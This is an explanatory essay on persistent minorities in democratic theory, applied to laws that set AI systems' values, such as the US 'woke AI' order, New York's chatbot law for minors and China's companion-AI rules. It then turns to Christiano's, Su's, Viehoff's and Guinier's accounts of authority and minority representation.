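# Persistent minorities and legislated values for AI systems

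## What is a persistent minority, and how can a law set an AI system's values?

A persistent minority is a sizeable group that never or almost never gets its way in votes. Philosophers of democracy treat such groups as a hard case for majority rule because they lose even when votes are counted fairly. The same problem arises when governments decide how AI systems should behave on contested moral and political questions.

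In a hypothetical case, a state legislature is about to vote on whether AI tutors may teach children that one religion is true. A strict religious community, about one voter in twelve, wants a tutor that speaks to its children as a believing teacher would. Almost everyone else wants tutors to describe religions without endorsing any. The community will lose this vote, and its members expect to lose the next ten like it, including votes on what a chatbot tells a fifteen-year-old about sex and whether it may advise a pregnant woman against an abortion. The process isn't rigged, since each member has one vote and officials count it.

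An AI value question is a contested moral or political question about how an AI system should answer or act, such as whether an AI tutor may endorse a religion. An AI value law is a statute, regulation or binding government order that settles such a question for the systems it covers.

### Losing once, losing always and suffering a wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Democracy* uses a stricter definition, on which a persistent minority always loses. Hardly any real group meets that test, since most win something occasionally, so it is more useful to say that a persistent minority "almost never" wins. The size condition excludes individuals with unusual views. The pattern comes from voting in blocks. When a society divides into groups whose members all vote alike, the smaller group loses every time, whatever the subject.

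Many people lose a vote on AI without belonging to such a group. Businesses, for example, lose some disputes over AI rules and win others, sometimes before anyone votes. In its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State called an early version of the state's chatbot bill "fundamentally flawed", and the legislature passed a later version anyway. But the Council had also objected to a private right of action, which would let individuals sue, and the enacted text contains none. In the same month that New York's governor signed the bill, federal officials introduced contract terms for AI vendors that they had softened after industry criticism.

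Majority tyranny occurs when a majority uses its votes to wrong a minority. If the legislators in the invented case closed the community's schools out of dislike, that would be tyranny, even if the community had won most earlier votes. But they might instead like the community, hold hearings in its towns and pay for a tutor that describes its faith accurately and politely. They would then be trying to treat its children well and, by their own standards, succeeding. The parents would still believe that a tutor which presents their faith as one option among many harms a child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that such a minority never agrees with the majority about what proper treatment is, and that its position can be highly oppressive even though nobody intends to oppress it. More good will from the majority would not solve this, because the two sides disagree about what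 good will requires.

### Majority rule, legitimacy and authority

Under majority rule, the option with more than half the votes wins. One common argument for majority rule is that it treats change and the existing arrangement equally. Requiring unanimity or a two-thirds vote for a change gives the existing arrangement an advantage.

Another argument for majority rule, which goes back to the political scientist Douglas Rae, concerns how often people get what they want. Suppose five people vote on a series of yes-or-no questions, and each is as likely to favour yes as no, independently of the others. Each person is on the winning side whenever at least two of the other four agree with them, which happens 11 times in 16. More generally, the Rae-Taylor theorem states that majority rule gives everyone the best expected result if each person is equally likely to prefer either option. Now suppose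 three of the five always vote one way and the other two always vote the opposite way, so the two lose every time. Each person still has one vote and the rule is the same, but Rae's argument gives the two no reason to like it. The argument depends on nobody knowing how often they will be in the majority, and these two know they never will be.

Legitimacy here means being morally justified in imposing a decision. Democratic authority is the capacity of democratic decisions to create a duty to obey, even in those who voted against them. Imposing a decision can be legitimate even when the decision creates no such duty. For example, a state might be justified in fining a company that breaks a chatbot law, because the law protects children, even if a company that sincerely rejected the law had no duty to obey it and no reason to comply except to avoid the fine. The philosopher Thomas Christiano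 argues that permanent defeat damages authority in particular, because the losers can see that the system treats them as inferiors.

An AI value law mainly binds the company that builds or runs the system, but the people who lost the vote are mostly users, so the law's authority over them is less direct. It might, for example, forbid parents to help a child get past an age check, or forbid a congregation to run its own AI tutor that breaks the law.

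### Where a law can reach a model's values

Developers shape how a model handles contested questions in several steps. They first pre-train it on a vast body of text, which leaves it able to produce almost any opinion found there. They then write a specification, a document that describes how the model should answer and what it should refuse. Next, they train the model on feedback. People, or other models applying the specification, compare and grade answers, and training makes the better-graded kinds of answer more likely. Once the model is part of a product, the developer or a reseller adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users usually do not see. Filters, often separate programs, block some requests and answers.

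Governments can intervene at any of these points by regulating the training data, the developer's aims in training, or the model's answers, or they can just require the developer to disclose information about them. The choice influences whom the law affects. An operator can apply a filter only to children in one state, but values trained into a model tend to apply wherever the model is used, including in countries whose citizens had no vote on the law.

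*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), guidance issued by the director of the White House budget office, lists these points in an appendix. A federal agency buying a model may ask what the developer did in pre-training and later training to affect factual accuracy, what the system prompts contain, which outputs the filters restrict, and how the model scored on tests for bias, such as paired prompts on political topics. It may also ask what a reseller changed. One item covers modifications made to comply with regulation from any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government", which is broad enough to cover both the Chinese government and the state of New York.

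### The US order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It directs agency heads to "procure only those LLMs developed in accordance with" two principles. (LLMs, or large language models, are the AI systems behind chatbots.) The first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". The second, ideological neutrality, requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The only example given of such a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The order also forbids developers to build "partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers on purpose, except where the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

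Although the order demands neutrality, it settles several value questions. Its opening section lists the incorporation of concepts like "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism" among the marks of DEI. Americans disagree about whether systemic racism is a fact about American life or an ideological dogma, and the order takes a side. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, argued soon after the signing that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable.

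The order covers only what the federal government buys, and its first section says the government should be hesitant to regulate models "in the private marketplace". A vendor can meet the neutrality principle's requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing its system prompt, specification or evaluations. Under Vought's guidance, the requirements apply to any LLM an agency procures, however the agency uses it. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encouraged agencies to follow the requirements there too. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to rewrite their procurement policies. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

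Agencies were still putting the order into practice in late 2026, and doing so unevenly. The Department of Energy (2026) sent instructions to its contracting staff in May. On 20 October, Pentagon official John Tenaglia sent out template contract language and described compliance as mandatory, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, chose softer wording. Its new clause, effective 19 October, mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have a model answer factually. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time, so the new wording may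 change less in practice than vendors hoped.

The order is an executive act. Congress never voted on it, and a later president could revoke it without Congress. Trump nonetheless presented it as the popular will, saying "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" (quoted in Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025). Majority rule supports the order at most indirectly, because voters chose a president on many issues at once and the president decided this one.

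### New York's law on chatbots and minors

Of the three instruments, New York's statute is the clearest case of a majority deciding a question about AI values. Both houses of the state's elected legislature passed it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) makes it "unlawful for an operator to provide unsafe AI companion features" to users under eighteen. Twelve features count as unsafe. Some, such as promoting suicide or producing sexual material for children, have hardly any defenders. Others concern manners and opinions. A chatbot may not "generate outputs that engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user" or produce "prompted or unprompted outputs framed as the covered AI companion's personal opinions". It may not suggest that it is human, claim a personal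 relationship with the child, or draw on personal matters the child confided more than twelve hours earlier. The attorney general can issue regulations adding other features that simulate companionship or are deceptive.

Legislators wrote the flattery clause broadly. According to the newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, an earlier draft covered only flattery that took priority over the user's safety, and the final text has no such qualification and doesn't define flattery. The law also defines "companion" broadly, as any generative system that converses in ordinary language and gives ongoing, adaptive responses, with exceptions for customer service, workplace tools and narrow technical or research assistants. It affects adults too, because an operator may offer the restricted features only after checking a user's age. The attorney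 general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. The law covers only users who are physically in New York.

Hochul defended the bill by pointing to "too many tragic incidents that should have been stopped", as Gioino (2026) reported in *'As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action'*. Neither that reason nor the bill's text is aimed at religion, but the community in the invented case would still have trouble in New York. A tutor that spoke to a child as a believing teacher would probably breach both the opinion clause and the clause against implying "an authority figure role". Legislators trying to protect children from dependence on machines would have ruled out something these parents consider good for their children, perhaps without ever noticing. More such votes are likely. State legislatures across the country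 are considering AI bills while Congress does little, according to Levy (2026) in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

### China's "core socialist values"

China's standard, the core socialist values, is the most openly moral of the three. The Communist Party has promoted this official list of twelve values, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law, since 2012. Regulators first applied the values to generative AI services through interim measures in 2023, then extended them to companion AI in the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services. Five government bodies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China published the companion AI measures on 10 April 2026, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The measures took effect on 15 July.

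Article 8 restricts outputs by forbidding providers to generate content that "violates socialist core values" (in Latham & Watkins's English summary), undermines national unity or promotes "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that discredit it. The December 2025 draft went further and would have required training data to be in line with "socialist core values and traditional Chinese culture", according to Rahmat Lim & Partners in *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*. The final measures apply to services offered to the public in China that simulate human personality and provide sustained emotional interaction, as Jiang (2026) reported in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*. Commenting on the draft, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) said it was unclear whether that description covered only companion apps or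 nearly every chatbot.

In *价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Value Embedding and Procedural Defence"), the Fudan University researcher 辛 (2026) contrasted the Chinese draft with earlier laws in New York and California. According to the paper, American law treats AI as a neutral tool and intervenes only against extremes such as self-harm, while China builds values into the design. The contrast has been weaker since October 2026. New York has now legislated on flattery and machine opinions, and the federal order already specified which judgments developers must keep out of the models they sell to the government.

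The more important difference is who made the rules. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey of the field by the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026), describes China's AI regulations as departmental rules and lesser normative documents that agencies issue under national statutes. The database Digital Policy Alert classifies the companion measures as an act of the executive. The American order is also an executive act, but the president who signed it had won a contested election, and his party could lose the next one to a rival that would repeal it. No rival party can compete with the Communist Party for power in China. Arguments about what majorities owe to those they outvote therefore do not apply directly to the Chinese rules. A Chinese citizen who rejects the core socialist values would have a more basic complaint, that there was no fair vote on them.

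## Why would losing every vote weaken the duty to obey?

Most people who lose a vote on a law accept that they ought to obey it anyway. Thomas Christiano has a theory of why they are usually right, which also implies that persistent minorities may be an exception. He wrote about such minorities in a 1994 article, set out his account of democratic authority in *The authority of democracy* (2004), and developed both in his book *The Constitution of Equality* (2008).

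### From disagreement to a duty

Christiano starts from the premise that a state's purpose is to establish justice among people who have to live together. Those people disagree about what justice requires, and their disagreements tend to follow their interests. Christiano (2015), in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, traces this to people's limited experience and powers of inference. A landlord will find the case against rent control easier to believe than a tenant will, even if both are honest.

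Under those conditions everyone has an interest in correcting other people's biases, because a group that makes the rules alone will tend to favour itself without noticing. Everyone also has an interest in being at home in the world, which Ten (2011), in *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, explains as a sense of fit, connection and meaning in the wider society, beyond what people get from the associations they choose. Finally, everyone has an interest in having others affirm them as an equal.

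Passing just laws isn't enough to serve these interests, because citizens disagree about which laws are just, and a law that treats a group fairly may look to that group like contempt. Christiano therefore adopts a principle of public equality, which requires a society to treat people as equals in a way they can all see. An equal say in making the laws meets this standard. Whatever citizens think of a new tax, each can see that nobody had more than one vote. Christiano thinks that basic liberal rights, such as freedom of conscience and association, also meet it, as does a guaranteed economic minimum. Most other ideas about justice are too controversial to meet it.

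The duty to obey follows from this. A citizen who withholds a tax because she thinks it unjust puts her own view of the shared rules above everyone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her as claiming a superior right to decide how people should arrange their common life. On Christiano's view, she treats her neighbours as inferiors and wrongs them even if the tax is unjust.

The argument assumes that citizens have roughly equal stakes in their society as a whole, though not necessarily in each law. Parents in the strict religious community described earlier care far more about AI tutors than a childless voter does, but that voter presumably has more at stake on another issue.

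### Having a vote that never changes anything

Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, argues that members of a persistent minority can vote but in effect lack the means to influence law and policy, because the majority can win without compromising with them. Nobody has to learn from their experience, and everyone can see that other people's ideas shape the institutions they live under.

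Permanent defeat therefore harms the same interests that made the vote important. Christiano reasons that if taking away people's votes violates public equality because it harms those interests, then permanent defeat violates it too. Since public equality was the reason to obey democratic decisions, the minority loses that reason.

Christiano's argument is weakest where it compares a persistent minority to people who have no vote. The minority can still speak in the legislature, make its opponents answer in public, and tip the balance if the majority splits. Its interests probably suffer less than those of people the law bars from voting. His argument requires that the minority's interests suffer enough to weaken the duty to obey, but he offers no way to measure this.

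Christiano distinguishes two kinds of limits on democratic authority. Some limits outweigh the reason to obey. Suppose a legislature votes for a war of aggression. A citizen has a reason to go along, because that is how she treats her fellow citizens as equals, but she has a stronger reason to refuse, because the war wrongs people abroad. She still has the first reason when she refuses. Other limits, which are called undercutting, remove the reason to obey. Christiano's example is a legislature that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. This is a small wrong, so if every democratic decision carried some weight, a whole legislature's decision ought to outweigh it. Yet hardly anyone thinks the decision binds. Christiano concludes that it had no weight, because the legislature had abandoned the equality that gave its decisions authority.

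The political theorist Corey Brettschneider objected that democracy would then be valuable only as a tool for protecting equality. Christiano replied that something can be valuable for its own sake but only under certain conditions. Many people, for example, value pleasure for its own sake, but not when a sadist enjoys someone's pain.

Greenaway (2015), in *Democracy and the Interests of the Entrenched Minority*, reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that there is a real duty to comply with democratic law, but that the emergence of an entrenched minority is a consequence bad enough to override it. If permanent defeat only outweighs the duty in this way, the losers must show that their situation is grave enough, and they still have some duty to obey in small matters. If it undercuts the duty instead, they need not show that any particular law harms them much.

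Even if a persistent minority has no duty to obey the legislature, it isn't free to ignore every law. People have duties not to kill or steal whatever the legislature decides, and they may have practical reasons to keep a legal system working. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the democracy loses authority over "at least" the minority, which leaves open whether other citizens still have to obey. Christiano thinks a democracy loses its authority altogether only when it violates basic rights in the most severe, widespread and unavoidable ways.

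### Who has to obey an AI value law?

Many users of an AI system never face a question of obedience. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine arguments for letting the affected public, and not just ethics experts, choose the values of AI systems. They think these arguments are stronger when based on coercion than on authority. A self-driving car can limit its speed without commanding its passenger to do anything, and an assistant that refuses to order meat likewise gives its user nothing to obey. The assistant may coerce the user on behalf of whoever chose its values, but only if the user has no easy alternative. If another assistant will place the order, or the user can walk to a butcher, the first assistant doesn't coerce the user, just as a vegan supermarket doesn't coerce its customers.

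Steingrüber and Baum are writing about how people should choose an AI's values. When a statute makes that choice, it also issues commands, mainly to operators and sometimes to users, and it removes alternatives, because every lawful AI tutor in the state will decline to speak as a believer. By their test, a law that covers the whole market is more likely to coerce people than one company's policy is. The US order on "woke AI" coerces private users much less, since it covers only what the federal government buys.

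Their critique still narrows Christiano's argument. When a child asks a tutor about God and gets a neutral answer, the child hasn't been given an order, so there is no duty to obey that permanent defeat could weaken. The parents can ask only whether the state was justified in imposing that answer, which is a question about legitimacy. Authority is at issue only when the state gives people orders, for instance through a law forbidding a religious publisher to sell a tutor that speaks as a believer.

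Steingrüber and Baum also ask what justifies the democratic procedure, given that some people may reasonably reject its rules. Christiano's answer is public equality, which he considers minimal enough for citizens of liberal democracies to share despite their other disagreements. A strict religious community might not share it, because its members might think that revealed truth should never have to compete on equal terms with human opinion. They could then deny having a duty to obey even before losing a vote, so their complaint would not be about permanent defeat.

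### Do a model's answers touch the three interests?

The interest in correcting bias applies most clearly. New York's legislators may have ruled out believing tutors for children without noticing. A group with some chance of winning could have made the bill's sponsors find out what it means to teach a faith from the inside. Such a mistake is also hard to notice afterwards, because it affects private conversations that legislators don't see.

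Whether the law affects people's sense of being at home in the world depends on how they use the AI system. A tutor that a child talks to for hours every week is part of the child's upbringing, as a school is, but a model that summarises contracts for a federal agency affects hardly anyone's sense of belonging.

People's interest in being affirmed as equals can suffer even if the model is perfectly polite. A tutor might describe the community's faith accurately and respectfully, but the community's members would still know that they had never influenced what the tutor may tell their children. On Christiano's account, the repeated defeats cause this harm. The federal order raises a sharper version of the problem, because Americans who think systemic racism is a plain fact can read in the order what their government thinks of their view.

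Some AI value laws would lose authority for a different reason. A law that stopped a congregation from running its own tutor for its members might violate freedom of conscience or association. For Christiano, a clear violation of core liberal rights is enough by itself to undercut a law's authority, even if the congregation won most other votes.

### Is losing only on AI enough?

Suppose a religious community loses every vote on AI but wins funding for its schools and an exemption from Sunday trading rules. It is probably not a persistent minority on Christiano's definition, which concerns elections and voting in general. Legislators have to take the community seriously, and it has the means to influence policy that a persistent minority lacks. *How to Justify Democracy to the "Constant Losers"* (Su, 2019) similarly requires a persistent minority to disagree with the majority on most issues,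 so radical feminists might qualify while campaigners for gun control would not.

The answer could change if AI systems took over much of teaching, medical advice and everyday information. Laws on AI values would then decide much of what the community cares about, and its victories on other issues would count for less. Christiano doesn't specify how to weigh issues against each other, so his definition doesn't determine whether winning ten votes on roads makes up for losing one on children's religious education.

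Christiano also doesn't specify the numbers. His definition requires a group "of significant size" that "never or almost never" gets its way. One voter in twelve is surely enough, but one in a thousand may not be. Su thinks some minimum size is necessary because a state has limited resources and cannot cater to every eccentric preference. "Almost never" is just as vague. Su illustrates a minimum level of success with 5 percent of decisions but doesn't defend that figure. A short voting record wouldn't show whether a group had reached that level. A group with a 5 percent chance of winning each vote, independent of the others, would lose all of its first ten votes about 60 percent of the time.

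Christiano is clearer about remedies. He thinks a persistent minority should get partial autonomy or strong rights of consultation, which he notes is close to what international law proposes for Indigenous peoples. He builds on Allen Buchanan's theory of secession, in which a group may gain a right to leave a state as a remedy for injustice, and adds permanent defeat to the list of injustices. He doesn't think permanent defeat justifies replacing democracy. That would require good evidence that the alternative would violate public equality much less often, and he doubts that giving power to an even smaller group will reliably protect minorities. He applies the same test to courts that strike down laws. They are justified if they reliably block violations of public equality and let other laws stand, and he is not sure that American courts do.

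### Ten's objection: this judges democracy by its results

Christiano maintains that a fair procedure creates a duty to obey even unjust laws. Yet he thinks that authority over a persistent minority fails, even though the minority has the fair procedure, the liberal rights and the economic minimum. Ten points out that Christiano's 2008 book explains this with a "minimum outcome standard", on which a group suffers injustice when its interests are satisfied below some threshold. If so, Ten argues, outcomes can destroy authority even when the procedure is fair.

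Ten then asks why only persistent minorities should benefit. A democracy may treat desperate migrants very unjustly, or punish some criminals far too harshly because voters believe myths about what long sentences achieve. These people may suffer more than a persistent minority does. Ten also denies that permanent defeat is a failure of equality. It results from how interests cluster, which may be accidental, and each member of the minority has the same vote and liberties as any other citizen.

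Christiano answers that the duty weakens because the minority has lost influence. He holds that every significant group must have "some minimum of input". A democracy that meets this and the other requirements of public equality keeps its authority even if it commits major injustices. In his 2015 replies, he grants that outcomes have a central role when public equality itself is at stake, but denies that they do otherwise.

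This answers the charge that any sufficiently bad result would cancel the duty to obey. It also weakens Ten's point about accidents, because public equality concerns what people can see, and they can see a pattern that nobody designed. But a group can get what it wants without having any influence. Suppose the legislature, out of kindness, exempts the religious community's tutors from the law without any input from the community. The parents' interests may now be well above the threshold, but the next legislature could cancel the exemption without consulting them. The exemption restores the law's authority if outcomes are what count, but not if input is. The input reading fits the rest of Christiano's theory better, since a gift from the majority doesn't help the parents correct the majority's biases.

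### Are equal votes all that equality requires?

Pure proceduralists deny that losing every vote is like having no vote. Su explains the dispute with an example adapted from a 1983 essay by the political theorist Peter Jones. Most people in a society put economic efficiency above everything else, while a few would give up some of it for a cleaner environment. The two goals often conflict, and the majority wins every time. Pure proceduralists think the environmentalists are unlucky but that nobody has treated them unequally.

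Defenders of this view often cite a theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952. For a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions. It always gives a result, even if that is a tie. It is anonymous, so the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. It is neutral, so it favours neither option in advance. And it is positively responsive, so if the options are tied and one voter moves towards one of them, that option wins. A rule that let ten environmentalists defeat ninety opponents would make each opponent's vote count for less. Niko Kolodny, whose version Su discusses at length, compares votes to equal weights on a scale, each adding the same amount whatever the others do. On his view, a person who had the same opportunity as everyone else to influence a decision is not subordinate to anyone merely because it went the other way.

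Pure proceduralists can also ask their critics what a fair distribution of wins would be. If ten environmentalists face ninety opponents, they might deserve to win half the decisions, a tenth of them, or some lower minimum. Su points out that people will disagree about this too, and that such disagreements are why they needed a voting procedure. The same objection applies to Christiano's threshold.

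The proceduralist case has a gap, because everyone has an equal chance of casting the deciding vote only if one ignores what is known about how people vote. The environmentalists know how people vote, just as the two permanent losers in the five-person example knew that Rae's argument for majority rule did not apply to them. Jones thought political equality should offer people a reasonable hope of getting some of what they want. Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that the majoritarian view overlooks the power that comes from numbers. Su reports that the philosopher Ben Saunders compares majority rule in a society with permanent losers to an offer "to toss a biased coin".

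In a 2010 article, *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, Saunders describes an alternative called lottery voting. Everyone casts a vote, an official draws one ballot at random, and that ballot decides the matter. An option's chance of winning therefore equals its share of the votes. Jones's environmentalists, who are ten voters in a hundred, would win about one decision in ten. The religious community, with one voter in twelve, would have about a 58 percent chance of winning at least one of ten votes on AI.

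Lottery voting treats all voters alike and all options alike. Unlike majority rule, it can produce different results from the same ballots, a possibility that May's theorem excludes by assumption. So equality between voters does not by itself require majority rule, and pure proceduralists need another reason to prefer it. They have good reasons, since under a lottery one-twelfth of the voters would occasionally decide what AI tutors may teach everybody's children, and a small faction could by chance strike down a rule against chatbots that encourage suicide. But the risk of losing the draw would also give the majority a reason to offer the religious community a compromise, a reason it never has under majority rule.

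### Would being heard be enough?

Su faults pure proceduralists for looking only at the fairness of the voting rules, and critics such as Christiano for concentrating on how often each group wins. People can also be equals in the discussion before a vote, which Su says requires three things: everyone is free to speak, others listen and take what they say seriously, and the discussion affects how people vote. Nobody can check whether citizens meet the last two conditions, because voters never have to explain themselves. A group that always loses therefore cannot tell whether the majority considered its arguments and rejected them or never listened. Su thinks it is reasonable for such a group to suspect that the majority never listened, and thinks this suspicion drives its members out of public life.

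Su proposes public justification as a remedy, meaning an institution through which the minority can put its case and get a reasoned answer. The environmentalists might then lose every vote and still have good reason to think that others had treated them as equals. In New York, where the attorney general can add to the list of banned chatbot features, the proposal might require the attorney general to publish a reply to religious parents before doing so. This would take little effort. It would also help correct bias, since an official who has to explain a rule to the people it burdens is more likely to notice how it affects them.

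But an official can also write the same courteous refusal ten times. Su's conditions require the discussion to affect votes, and if ten rounds have changed neither a vote nor a clause, the parents have some reason to doubt that it does. The majority may have listened carefully each time and simply disagreed. Its published reasons would help the parents judge whether it had listened, but would not give them any control over their children's tutors. Christiano demands some minimum of input, which seems to mean more than a hearing, although his remedy of strong consultation rights could be much like Su's.

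### Equality without a right to win

Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (2014), agrees with Christiano that democratic authority comes from equality but rejects his explanation. Viehoff argues that respect for other people's judgment is a reason to let them speak, and perhaps to give them a vote, but not to obey them when they are wrong. He also rejects the appeal to people's interest in controlling their own lives, because a duty to obey majority decisions gives each citizen a tiny share of control over millions of other people and takes away a large share of control over their own life.

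Viehoff starts instead from relationships such as marriage. If one spouse earns far more and uses that power to settle every disagreement, the two are not living as equals, even if the richer one means well. Similarly, citizens disagree about taxes and property but need common rules, and the powerful could impose theirs. Citizens can avoid this by treating the result of an equal procedure as binding. The result has authority because nobody had more of a say than anyone else, so a decision made by tossing a coin or taking turns could also have authority.

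On this view, permanent defeat weakens the duty to obey much less. Viehoff regards losing, even on issues people hold dear, as part of democratic politics. A democratic decision lacks authority if the procedure is too unequal or too likely to produce injustice, or if citizens vote for their own benefit with no concern for the others. A well-meaning majority that always outvotes the religious community may avoid all three faults. The community's best reply is that Viehoff wants people to have equal control of their relationship over time, and a bloc that wins every vote looks rather like the richer spouse. The comparison is imperfect because no single member of the majority has more power than a member of the minority.

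Viehoff's theory may nonetheless give the outvoted parents a stronger case than Christiano's, because it creates a duty to obey only where people need a common rule. A country needs a single tax code, but it doesn't obviously need a single kind of AI tutor, since one family's children can learn from a believing tutor while the neighbours' children use a neutral one. If no common rule is needed, the parents have no duty of this kind to accept the majority's choice, however many votes they have lost. Supporters of the law would answer that its purpose is to protect children, including the community's own. If the law did protect their children, the parents would have a reason to comply, but they and the majority disagree about whether it does.

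## Should each group get its turn at winning?

Christiano's theory concerns what people owe to a majority that always defeats them. The American legal scholar Lani Guinier instead asked what gives a majority a reason to treat the losers well. She argued that where it has none, the losers should get a turn at winning.

### When winners may need the losers

A majority that could break up has a practical reason to be fair, because some of its members may join today's losers and form the next government. In *The Tyranny of the Majority*, a 1994 talk with the same title as her book of essays, Guinier credits this idea to James Madison and compares it to the golden rule. A reviewer of the book in Boston Review illustrated the idea with a hypothetical district of 80 white voters, 45 of them Democrats and 35 Republicans, and 20 Black voters. The Democrats need six Black votes to reach 51 and the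 Republicans need sixteen, so both parties have a reason to offer Black voters something. But if the Democrats would lose ten white votes by courting those six, they won't try.

Guinier had seen this happen in Phillips County, Arkansas, where she challenged the election rules in the mid-1980s as a civil rights lawyer for the NAACP Legal Defense Fund. Black residents made up 53 percent of the county's population but 44 percent of its electorate. A candidate for countywide office needed more than half the votes to win, and if nobody got that, the top two met in a runoff two weeks later. Sam Whitfield, a Black candidate, came first in one opening round with about 44 percent and then had to face a single white opponent. Whitfield testified that the third-placed candidate, a white farmer, had privately called him the best qualified but said he could not publicly support Whitfield and remain in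 the county. No Black candidate had won a countywide election there that century. The plaintiffs lost because, as Guinier tells it, the judge thought an attack on the majority requirement was an attack on democracy.

Guinier thought majority rule is fair when it is the "rule of shifting majorities" (quoted in Lewyn, 1994, *How Radical Is Lani Guinier?*), in which people who lose on one issue help form the majority on another. She thought a fixed majority should share power. She illustrated this with a magazine picture of six children choosing a game. Four wanted tag and two wanted hide-and-seek. When she asked her four-year-old son what they would play, he said tag first and then hide-and-seek.

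A second defence of winner-take-all elections is that people who lose in one district may be looked after by a representative whom like-minded voters elected in a neighbouring one. In *51% of the Vote Should Not Mean 100% of Power*, Guinier also rejects this defence for places with a fixed majority, because it fails if the same group has the majority in every district.

Christiano objects to a fixed majority because it violates public equality, however kindly it behaves, while Guinier objects because nothing restrains it. The legislators in the AI tutor example mean well and may keep treating the religious community politely for years, but voters would not punish them if they stopped.

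President Bill Clinton nominated Guinier to head the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division on 29 April 1993. A Wall Street Journal headline called her one of "Clinton's Quota Queens", and on 3 June he withdrew the nomination, calling her ideas "anti-democratic". Her former colleague Karlan writes in *Democracy and Dis-Appointment* (1995) that he had just read one of her articles during a 75-mile helicopter ride. The "quota" label was wrong, because that article criticised civil rights lawyers for caring too much about the number of Black officials. *Lani Guinier's Constitution* (The American Prospect, 1993) granted that many opponents had misunderstood her work, but held that centrist Democrats had correctly seen how far her racial politics differed from theirs.

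### Seven votes for one candidate

Guinier's best-known proposal was cumulative voting, which many companies use to elect their boards. Each voter gets as many votes as there are seats and may give several or all of them to one candidate.

Suppose 800 people are electing a seven-member council, and each has seven votes to distribute as they like. If 101 of them give all their votes to one candidate, she gets 707. The other 699 voters have 4,893 votes, enough to give seven candidates of their own 699 each. They cannot put all seven ahead of her, so she wins a seat. In general, a united group is certain of one seat if its share of the voters is larger than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of seats. With seven seats, that is one eighth. *The Triumph of Tokenism* (Guinier, 1991) includes this formula. If voters could give each candidate only one vote, the 699 could take every seat.

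The religious community, with one voter in twelve, would fall short of an eighth and could be sure of a member only on a body with at least twelve seats.

Chilton County, Alabama, adopted the seven-seat version in 1988 to settle a lawsuit. Black residents were only 9.9 percent of its voting-age population, and none had won a seat on the county commission that century, according to Kirksey, Engstrom and Still, in *Cumulative Voting in an Alabama County*. Bobby Agee, a Black funeral director, won a seat at the first election under the new system. When he stood again in 1992, an exit poll of 702 voters found that about 67 percent of Black voters supported him, and 85 percent of those supporters gave him all seven votes. Only 13 percent of the other voters gave him any. He finished second of fourteen candidates, with 9.7 percent of all the votes cast. He could win with less than an eighth of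 the votes because the other voters didn't spread theirs perfectly over seven rivals, which is the worst case the formula assumes.

Agee won a sixth term in 2008, according to The Clanton Advertiser's *Agee remembers his roots* (2009). The county still used cumulative voting in November 2024, when Sheila Hall became the first Black commissioner since Agee, according to Reeder's *Results & Coverage* (2024). The system also helped Republicans, though nobody had designed it for them. They gained at every election after the change and eventually took a 4–3 majority on the commission. Kent Lowrey, a Republican commissioner, told The Mobile Register that cumulative voting had drawn Black votes away from white Democrats. He may have overstated its effect, since white Southerners were moving to the Republicans anyway. But if he was right, Black voters lost some of their influence over the other commissioners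 when they gained one of their own.

Cumulative voting also requires a minority to coordinate its votes. Richard Briffault, in *Lani Guinier and the Dilemmas of American Democracy*, describes 1,000 voters filling three seats, with a minority of 300 split 170 to 130 between two candidates. Each voter has three votes, so if the minority's voters give all of theirs to their preferred candidate, the two candidates get 510 and 390. The majority can give each of its three candidates 700 votes and win every seat. Briffault prefers the single transferable vote, under which voters rank the candidates. The weaker minority candidate would drop out, those 130 ballots would pass to the stronger one, and the resulting 300 votes would be enough for a seat. He also points to Illinois, which elected its lower house by cumulative voting in three-member districts from 1870 to 1980. Party leaders there often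 agreed to put up only three candidates for the three seats, so voters had no choice to make.

### A seat on the losing side

If a council member loses every vote six to one, the people who elected her still have no say in the council's decisions. Guinier cites Etowah and Russell Counties in Alabama, where court cases led to the election of the first Black county commissioners. The white commissioners then refused to share control over spending on the road shops, which she describes as the one resource the commission controlled. A three-judge court dismissed the Black commissioners' challenge because it concerned the influence of representatives, not the voting power of their constituents. Lewyn notes that the Supreme Court also declined to treat the loss of commissioners' powers as a loss of voting rights.

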